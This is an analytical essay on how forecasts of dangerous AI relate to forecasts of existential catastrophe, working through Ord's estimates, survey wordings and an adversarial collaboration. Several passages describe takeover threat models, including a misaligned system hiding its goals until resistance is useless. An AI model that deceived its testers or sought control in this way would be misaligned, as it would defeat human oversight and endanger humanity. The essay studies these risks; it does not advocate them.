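# From dangerous AI to existential catastrophe: how far apart the two forecasts are and how to get from one to the other

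## What the two forecasts say, and why they are often treated as one

There are two kinds of forecast about the long-term danger of artificial intelligence. One is the probability that people will build AI that surpasses and could threaten them. The other is the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future. More has to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen, so a forecaster can consistently think dangerous AI likely and catastrophe unlikely. Even so, people often quote the two forecasts as one number.

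Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses both numbers in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the risks that could destroy humanity's prospects. He starts from a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that by 2061 an AI system would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the chapter that *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reprints, he warns that the survey is better evidence of what experts find plausible than of when such a system will arrive. His own estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years is about 1 in 10.

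In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord breaks that figure down. He puts the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50%. If that happens, he gives humanity an 80% chance of coming through the transition in charge of its own future. This implies that superhuman AI would have about a 1 in 5 chance of leading to existential catastrophe, and multiplying that by the 50% gives 10%.

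The 50% has much better support than the 20%. Ord can cite surveys of experts and of the public that give about the same figure as his 50%, but the 20% is his own judgement. He sees little reason to put humanity's chances above 80%, because the researchers who try to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. He says that someone who put the total risk at 2% would not be far from him, because in so uncertain an area a little evidence can move an estimate by a factor of five. In the caption to his table of estimates, he allows that each could easily be three times higher or lower, so his 1 in 10 stands for anything from about 3% to 30%. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject.

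### The terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. *Dangerous superintelligence* is superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests, whether or not it succeeds in acting on those goals. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and humans cannot take it back. *Disempowerment* is a broader term for humans losing meaningful control over their future, whether or not they survive. They might lose it by gradually handing it over.

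Ord defines an *existential catastrophe* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It can take three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea, similarly defined it as the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. Bostrom's definition covers more than humanity, which could matter if AI systems outlived humans and flourished.

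*Extinction* is narrower than existential catastrophe, since it requires the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and notes that disempowerment could happen without any acute disaster and even amid material prosperity. An existential catastrophe could therefore leave everyone alive. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity (forecasters often set the bar at 10%) but may still leave room for recovery, so a disaster could kill billions of people without being existential.

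### How one forecast turns into the other

Getting from the first forecast to the second requires a conditional probability, which is the chance of one event in only those cases where another event happens. If the century could go in a thousand equally likely ways, then on Ord's figures AI more intelligent than humanity appears in 500 of them, and humanity loses its future in 100 of those 500. The conditional probability of catastrophe, given such AI, is 100 out of 500, while the unconditional probability of catastrophe by this route is the same 100 out of all 1,000.

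Write D for the arrival of dangerous superintelligence, and E for an existential catastrophe in which AI is a main cause. Every future that contains E either contains D as well or does not, so the probability of E is the sum of two products:

**P(E) = P(D) × P(E given D) + P(not D) × P(E given not D)**

P(E given D) is *the step*. It is short if it is close to 1, meaning that dangerous superintelligence almost always leads to existential catastrophe, and long if it is far below 1. The second product covers existential catastrophes from AI that happen without dangerous superintelligence, such as those caused by people misusing weaker systems. The sum is the *total existential risk from AI*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of dangerous superintelligence is 40%, the step is 30%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in futures without dangerous superintelligence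 is 5%. The total is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.03, or 15%.

Subtracting one forecast from the other shows when they would agree:

**P(D) − P(E) = P(D) × (1 − the step) − P(not D) × P(E given not D)**

On the right, the first product is the probability of dangerous superintelligence without catastrophe, and the second is the probability of catastrophe without dangerous superintelligence. The two forecasts cover the same futures only if both products are zero. If dangerous superintelligence is possible but not certain, that requires a step of exactly 1 and no other route to catastrophe. The two probabilities could still be equal by coincidence when the forecasts cover different futures. For example, if dangerous superintelligence has a 50% chance, the step is 90%, and the chance of catastrophe otherwise is 10%, then P(E) is 45% plus 5%, or 50%, the same as P(D).

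Dividing someone's forecast of catastrophe by their forecast of dangerous AI overstates the step from one to the other if the catastrophe forecast includes routes that bypass dangerous AI. In the invented example, the division gives 15/40, or 37.5%, but the true step is 30%, because three of the 15 percentage points don't pass through dangerous superintelligence. Ord avoids this problem by stating his 20% directly. It is harder to say whether his 1 in 10 is a total for AI. MichaelA lists several kinds of catastrophe it might include: AI that doesn't try to follow its operators' wishes, AI that tries but makes a ruinous mistake, AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator, and AI with no goals of its own that upsets the balance between nuclear powers. Ord's chapter concentrates on AI seizing control and mentions misuse and a slow slide into AI control as "other threats".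 If his figure leaves them out, his total for AI would have to be higher than 1 in 10.

### What a forecast of "dangerous" AI counts

Published forecasts of arrival seldom estimate P(D) itself. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panel members will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve within a few years, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

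This AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote on the same page instead sets the standard at top human performance on the vast majority of tasks.) That is a demanding condition, but weaker than superintelligence, because a system could meet it and still lose to the best professionals. Other definitions in use are less demanding. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus because a model could easily meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

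The 80% is also not a forecast about an AGI's goals. An AGI that did exactly what its users wanted would meet the institute's definition just as well as a treacherous one. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. That period ends before the median expert's date for AGI, so it is weak evidence about what they expect afterwards, but these experts clearly don't use "AGI" to mean ruin. Multiplying their 80% by Ord's one in five gives 16%, but nobody has made that forecast. Ord's estimate assumes something more intelligent than humanity, while the 80% includes futures in which AI stops short of that.

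Even for systems that are strong enough, "dangerous" has three readings, and a forecast means something different under each.

On the loosest reading, dangerous AI is AI capable enough to be a threat. Ord uses this reading in a newer forecast. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), he gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems so capable that "if they wanted to, they could take over the world" and that also double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He calls this the deadline for alignment, the point by which people need to have solved the problem. His forecast is about capability and leaves the systems' goals open, so it does not predict that AI will turn on humanity in 2038.

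The middle reading, which is the sense of D above, adds misalignment. Ord expects misalignment because of how developers train AI. He argues that human values are too complex to write down as a reward and that researchers are not close to inferring them in full from human behaviour, so an attempt to instil them would produce a flawed copy. If this argument is right, a system that fits the loosest reading also fits the middle one, but the argument doesn't show that the system has any means of doing harm.

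On the strictest reading, the system must also be in a position to act. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability as one of several conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system. The others include autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They add that even all of these together are not sufficient. A misaligned superintelligence confined to a well-guarded computer and never let out would count as dangerous on the middle reading but not on the strictest.

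A stricter reading of "dangerous AI" assumes more at the start, so less has to be added to reach existential catastrophe. The table below shows this by holding Ord's total fixed. Only the first row is his. The other two assume, for illustration, that half of all superhuman AI would be misaligned, that half of the misaligned cases would be in a position to act, and that every catastrophe comes from those cases.

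| What "dangerous" means | Chance of dangerous AI | Remaining step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable enough to be a threat | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Capable and misaligned | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Capable, misaligned and placed to act | 12.5% | 80% | 10% |

Two people could therefore report steps of 20% and 80% and agree about everything, so it would be a mistake to treat the difference as a disagreement. Combining figures from different rows is a worse mistake. Multiplying the 50% in the top row by the 80% in the bottom row gives a 40% chance of catastrophe, four times the 10% that either row supports.

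The choice of reading can also change which part of the identity a catastrophe counts under. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not the system itself goes rogue. He imagines a doomsday cult that asks the system for help with a virus and gets it. On the loosest reading, this disaster follows from dangerous AI and belongs to the step. On the middle reading, it belongs to the other routes, because the system did as its users asked and so was never dangerous.

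### Why people run the forecasts together

Some people merge the forecasts on purpose, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly lead to existential catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes "a small but vocal contingent of pessimists" who take human extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI. For someone with that view, the probability of existential catastrophe given dangerous AI is close to 1, and quoting one number for both events is nearly harmless, provided that other routes to catastrophe add little.

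The thought behind it also appears in Ord. He argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own fate because of their mental abilities. If people build something that surpasses them in almost every domain, he says, they should expect to lose that control "without a very good plan" for keeping it. His 80% is an estimate of the chance that humanity would keep it. Without that qualification, control would follow automatically from intelligence, and the only thing left to forecast would be whether anyone builds the machine. The analogy also has an obvious gap, because chimpanzees did not design human beings, test them or decide where to put them to work. Ord answers part of this objection by arguing that a misaligned system could foresee human interference and hide its goals until resistance was useless. In that case, the tests might show nothing. Much of the disagreement about the step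 from dangerous AI to existential catastrophe is about how much the designers' head start would help.

Bales and colleagues break the route from dangerous AI to catastrophe into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would deploy such systems. They say the arguments make the danger plausible but fall well short of proving it. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, assigned probabilities to stages of this kind. Sienicki and Sienicki reject the inference from advanced intelligence to human extinction, arguing that evidence for one link in such a chain doesn't support all of it. They say a case for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail across a geographically dispersed population. None of this shows that the two forecasts are far apart. Someone could work through all four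 questions and still conclude that dangerous AI would lead to catastrophe with a probability near 1, but a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't answer those questions.

The two forecasts are often treated as one partly because people use the same words for both. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster, but there is no agreed definition of the disaster. One person may mean extinction, and another a takeover that leaves people alive. More careful terms can also cover a range of outcomes. Nielsen uses "xrisk" as shorthand for a range that includes events which "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions. Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic" both for globally devastating harm and for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Both texts state their usage, but people who quote a number from such a text seldom include the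 explanation.

Headlines and summaries also lose the distinction between existential catastrophe and outcomes such as human extinction. Ord's best-known figure is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes, and AI accounts for roughly ten of the roughly seventeen percentage points, as *Critical review of The Precipice* notes. NTI's *Risky Business* reports the 1 in 6 as a chance of human extinction, and The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity* reports it as the chance of a "civilization-ending catastrophe". The web page for the interview by Wiblin and colleagues lists Ord's estimate of "unaligned AI causing human extinction" as a topic. But in the interview he says, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", and explains that an AI that had gone badly wrong might well keep humans around as the most interesting thing within its reach.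 His 10% is the chance that humanity loses control of its future, and he gives no separate figure in the interview for everyone dying.

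## How to tell what a published risk estimate counts

Ord explained at length what his 10% meant, and people still misreported it. Many estimates come with only a sentence of explanation. Before comparing or combining them, a reader needs to ask four questions:

1. Which outcome does the estimate count? It could be the death of every human, the death of most humans, or a loss of control that everyone survives.
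2. By what date?
3. Conditional on what? The forecaster may be assuming that superintelligence arrives, or that governments do nothing to slow it down.
4. Caused by what? Some forecasters count only misaligned systems, while others include people misusing systems that do as they are told.

Forecasters often leave some of these questions unanswered. Noticing the omission is useful because readers tend to fill the gap with their own assumptions.

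### Hubinger's and Hinton's 10%

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, backed him in a post on X, quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

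The outcome in Hubinger's estimate is extinction, the narrowest of the outcomes that forecasts usually count. In a CNN report that Scripps News republished, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that people who talk about extinction mean it literally, "like the last human drawing the last breath". A takeover that left some people alive would not count. Hubinger's probability of existential catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as his probability of extinction, and could be much higher.

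The forecast period ends in September 2036, ten years after the post, but several readers got this wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's "within the next decade" and Coxon's "by the end of the decade", but the summary above the article describes the 10% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". Shendruk quotes the post word for word and then restates it as a forecast for 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

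Hubinger stated no condition, so his figure should cover every way the decade could go, including futures in which superintelligence doesn't arrive or governments hold it back. Financial Express reports that the estimate is his, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Nearly all of his 10% must then come from systems that don't exist yet. Someone who agrees with him and gives such systems a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 must also believe that, once built, they would have more than a 20% chance of killing everyone before the decade ends.

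The cause Hubinger had in mind is less clear. He also wrote that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests he meant misaligned systems. But Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad routes that worry experts: humans losing control of AI and humans using it as a weapon. If a terrorist killed everyone with a virus that an obedient AI had designed, some people would say that AI had killed all humans and others would blame the terrorist.

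According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, a presenter on the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he, too, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, replied that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Accepting 10% as reasonable is weaker than making his own forecast, and weaker than Hubinger's "more than 10%".

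The word "could" in the presenter's question can mislead. Taken literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which is close to the loosest reading of "dangerous AI" in the previous section. Hinton and the presenter almost certainly meant the chance that AI *will* kill everyone. The same phrase appears in news reports of Hubinger's post, and anyone who reads it literally mistakes a forecast of catastrophe for a forecast of dangerous AI.

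### Matching numbers, different outcomes

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* compares Hinton's 10% with a 10% from a panel of experts convened by researchers at MIT. It presents the panel's figure as less alarming, which is true only because the outcome is much milder. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the panel's definition of catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a financial crash that killed nobody could qualify.

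The panel's 10% applies to each risk separately, so it isn't a total either. The 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030. In a chart that Scribner reproduces, the most likely cause is dangerous AI capabilities, at 21.5% if companies and governments carry on as they are, so the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 is at least that high. With cost-effective safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10% in the experts' estimates. A journalist can therefore report very different numbers from the same panel, depending on which scenario they choose.

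Conditions matter even more in some of the extinction forecasts that followed Coxon's resignation. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Quoting the 70% alone treats that condition as certain to hold, so it has to be removed before Williams's figure can be compared with Hubinger's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of no regulation or slowdown, and that the risk with either is 10%. The unconditional risk is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%.

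Estimates labelled *p(doom)* can differ in the same ways. Shendruk defines the term as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and her table of prominent people's estimates lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Scribner reports the same range as Amodei's estimate of "a catastrophic outcome", which would not necessarily mean extinction.

One forecaster can give different probabilities for different AI outcomes. In a 2023 post called "My views on doom", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for AI takeover, for most humans dying, and for an irreversibly damaged future. They differ because the events only partly overlap. A takeover could leave most people alive, and a war fought with AI-designed weapons could kill most people without any takeover. If a takeover can't be undone and counts as irreversible damage, a damaged future must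 be at least as likely as a takeover. Most humans dying could be more or less likely than a takeover. A question about Christiano's "p(doom)" therefore has no single right answer unless it names the event.

Christiano's more recent warning has no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano was describing loss of control, although the headline refers to extinction.

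### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures for what AI researchers in general believe come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group has run it four times, starting with the 2016 round that Ord used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, which drew 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The group ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, so its results predate nearly two years of progress in AI.

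Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the main results of the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the researchers responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The survey asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. A minority with very high answers pulls the mean far above the median, so a journalist could accurately report the average researcher's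 view as either 10% or 18%, depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

The outcome combines two of Christiano's categories, and respondents gave one probability for both. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says the group chose the broad wording because it cares about anything that is effectively the end of humanity. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low, since some respondents described other outcomes in their comments. Headlines in January 2024 had already left out the second half of the question. They reported the 2023 median as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

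Hubinger is much more pessimistic than the median researcher in the latest round, although both say about 10%. His figure is for extinction alone within ten years. The researchers' 10% covers extinction and disempowerment together, with no time limit, so their median for extinction within a decade can't be above 10% and is probably far below it.

AI Impacts also varied the question, which gives a rare look at how much the wording matters. In 2023 it randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions:

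| Version of the 2023 question | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |

Every catastrophe caused by losing control of advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the probability in the second version can't be higher than in the first, yet the median answer was twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording is a more likely explanation than a difference between the groups. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%.

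The time limit made no difference to the median. Perhaps the researchers expect nearly all of the danger within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

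Adding a condition could have a larger effect, but the evidence is poor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard survey that adapted the first version and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range. The word should have raised people's answers if they took it to mean that nobody restrains AI development. However, people who attend an event on existential risk are probably more worried than most, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, so the condition may explain little of the gap.

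### Converting between dates

A reader who wants to compare Hubinger's ten-year figure with a forecast for the century has to assume something about how the risk changes over time. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant. If humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in each decade that it reaches, then it has a 90% chance of surviving one decade, and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of surviving two. From 2026 to 2100 is 7.4 decades:

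**P(extinction by 2100) = 1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%**

If Ord's 1 in 10 risk over a century is spread evenly, it comes to about 1% per decade, roughly a tenth of Hubinger's rate. Ord's estimate also covers a broader outcome, so the gap would be larger if both counted the same one.

But a constant rate suits a danger like asteroids, which are about as likely to strike in one decade as in another. The danger from superintelligence may come mostly when it first appears. If humanity gets through the early years with its systems aligned and under control, later decades might add little. Suppose that catastrophe follows soon after arrival or not at all, that arrival is equally dangerous whenever it happens, and that there is no other route to extinction. Then only the chance of arrival changes with the date:

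**P(extinction by 2100) = P(extinction by 2036) × P(arrival by 2100) ÷ P(arrival by 2036)**

Converting a 10% risk for the decade into a risk for the century requires a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, which Hubinger's post doesn't contain. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2036, and certain that it will by 2100, should convert the 10% into about 11% (10% × 1 ÷ 0.9). Someone who thinks arrival has a 20% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100 should convert it into 40% (10% × 0.8 ÷ 0.2). The second person must also think that superintelligence would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it arrived, compared with about 11% for the first.

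Forecasts of AI progress differ too much to settle how much of the risk falls within the decade. In the latest AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when all occupations could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. If the first date is a fair guide to superintelligence, less than half of the chance of arrival falls before 2036, and a 10% risk for the decade would become more than 20% by 2100, provided that arrival by then is nearly certain. If the second date is the better guide, most of the danger would come much later.

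Hinton has given estimates for different periods. In September he called a 10% risk within a decade reasonable. The next month, according to DoNews' Chinese-language report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, he told an interviewer that the chance of extinction over the coming decades was 10–20%. At a constant 10% per decade, the risk would reach 19% after two decades and 27% after three, so the two estimates are more consistent if most of the risk comes early. They may also just be rough. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is offering a "gut feeling".

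### Are the numbers empty?

Shendruk thinks these probabilities don't deserve this much arithmetic, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts rest on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a hundred years of safety data, but AI has never driven a species like ours to extinction, so there is no base rate to start from. She adds that averaging many experts' answers doesn't fix this, because the average is as baseless as the answers.

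Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic complaint. She says in the CNN report on Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that people must be able to prove or disprove them.

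The usual reply is that these numbers express *degrees of belief*, meaning how confident a person is that something will happen given everything they know, and were never measurements. Hinton defends his figure this way in the interview that DoNews covers, where he says that he isn't predicting anything and wants to convey that the risk is serious. He says nobody would get into a car if they were told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. AI Impacts argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on a guess about the future. Making the guess explicit at least lets others criticize it.

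Some of that criticism doesn't require data about extinction. A person's probability of extinction shouldn't exceed their probability of existential catastrophe, their figure for this decade shouldn't exceed their figure for the century, and their figure for one cause shouldn't exceed their figure for all causes. Anyone who gave 10% for extinction by 2036 and 5% for existential catastrophe by 2100 would have made a mistake, whatever the true risk is. Such checks do find real problems. In the AI Impacts results, the median answer was higher for the wording about losing control than for the broader wording.

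However, consistency doesn't make a belief accurate. One person could consistently say 1% and another 90%. Some people also may not have a stable belief to report. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for their answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction probabilities people gave were nearly a million times lower than in the ordinary format. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone whose real guess was one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good defence of the survey's median, but such a large effect is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the exact answers.

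Khlaaf's complaint is strongest against undated forecasts such as Irving's, which no amount of survival could refute. Dated forecasts are partly testable. Williams gave humanity a 30% chance of surviving three years if there is no regulation or slowdown, while a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives it a 99% chance. Surviving those three years under those conditions would be substantial evidence against Williams's forecast. Surviving until 2036 would be much weaker evidence against someone who put the risk by then at 10%, because they already gave survival a 90% chance.

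Collecting more answers doesn't help much if they all draw on the same guesses. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The models' training data probably includes the surveys and the arguments over them, so the match with the researchers' median isn't independent confirmation.

The critics are right that a 10% risk of extinction has far less support than a 10% chance of rain, and nobody should make much of the difference between 10% and 15%. But a person who says 10% does disagree with one who says 0.1%, and the two should want different precautions. Exactly what they disagree about depends on the answers to the four questions, which the table gives for the main estimates so far.

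| Estimate | Outcome | By when | Condition | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: about 10% | Existential catastrophe | Within 100 years | None stated | Unaligned AI |
| Hubinger, September 2026: over 10% | Extinction | September 2036 | None stated | AI, probably misaligned superintelligence |
| Hinton, September 2026: 10% "not unreasonable" | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated | AI, route left open |
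| Hinton, October 2026: 10–20% | Extinction | The coming decades | None stated | AI, route left open |
| Irving, 2026: about 50% | Extinction | No date | None stated | AI, route left open |
| Williams, 2026: 70% (reported) | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | AI, route left open |
| AI Impacts, December 2024: median 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None stated | Any future AI advances |
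| AI Impacts, 2023, control wording: median 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None stated | Human inability to control AI |
| MIT panel, late 2025: over 10% for each of 18 risks | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | 2030 | Current course continues | Each risk separately, including misuse |

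## What people who forecast both events imply about the step between them

If someone forecasts both events, dividing their probability of catastrophe by their probability of dangerous AI gives their estimate of the step, or an upper limit on it if their forecast of catastrophe includes other routes. We can't do this with Hubinger's 10%, because he didn't say how likely superintelligence is to arrive by 2036.

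Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute allow this kind of division. Participants in a small 2023 study forecast both the arrival of powerful AI and existential catastrophe. Participants in a 2022 tournament forecast AI catastrophe and AI extinction, so their forecasts cover only the last step, from catastrophe to extinction.

### The adversarial collaboration

An *adversarial collaboration* is a study in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the institute ran in April and May 2023 and published in March 2024. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had each put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The other eleven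 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find this "concerned" group, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

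In this study, *powerful AI* is AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

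The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the project. The last row divides the second by the first.

| By 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.12% | 20% |
| Implied step | 0.13% | 23% |

The two groups almost agree about whether powerful AI will arrive. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards. The probabilities of existential catastrophe that their forecasts imply if powerful AI does arrive differ by a factor of about 170.

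Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked each side to summarise the other's best arguments. Both sides did this well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they disagree.

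### How far a ratio of medians can mislead

Dividing one median by another is not the same as working out each person's step and taking the median of those. Three invented forecasters show how large the difference can be:

| | Dangerous AI | Catastrophe | Own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Ben | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Cal | 10% | 8% | 80% |
| Median | 50% | 9% | 50% |

The median catastrophe forecast divided by the median arrival forecast is 9 ÷ 50, or 18%, but the median forecaster puts the step at 50%.

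The institute's own data show that a group's median forecasts need not add up as one person's should. Participants divided their probability for the period up to 2100 among eleven outcomes that Rosenberg and colleagues intended to be mutually exclusive, so each person's answers should add up to about 100%, but the sceptics' eleven medians add up to only 78%.

The median ratio in each group could be higher than the table suggests, but hardly any lower. Nobody can give powerful AI more than a 100% chance, so each person's ratio is at least as large as their own forecast of catastrophe. The median ratio must therefore be at least 0.12% for the sceptics and at least 20% for the concerned group.

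The bigger problem is that the institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the factor of 170 doesn't measure how far apart forecasters are in general. Each group also had only eleven people, so one or two different recruits could have moved its median. Final forecasts varied widely within each group, from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 2% in the sceptical group. The least worried member of the concerned group was much closer to the most worried sceptic than to the concerned median.

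### Powerful AI is not yet dangerous AI

The implied steps start from powerful AI, which, like the AGI in the institute's 2026 survey, doesn't have to be superintelligent or misaligned. The sceptics' 0.13% therefore combines the chances that powerful AI becomes superintelligent before 2100, that the superintelligence is misaligned, and that it then ruins humanity's future. Only the last is the step from dangerous superintelligence to catastrophe.

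Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement. Two concern whether dangerous superintelligence will arrive. The groups differ on how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, and on how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The other two sources concern the step from dangerous AI to existential catastrophe. Here the groups differ on whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and on how well society would respond to the danger.

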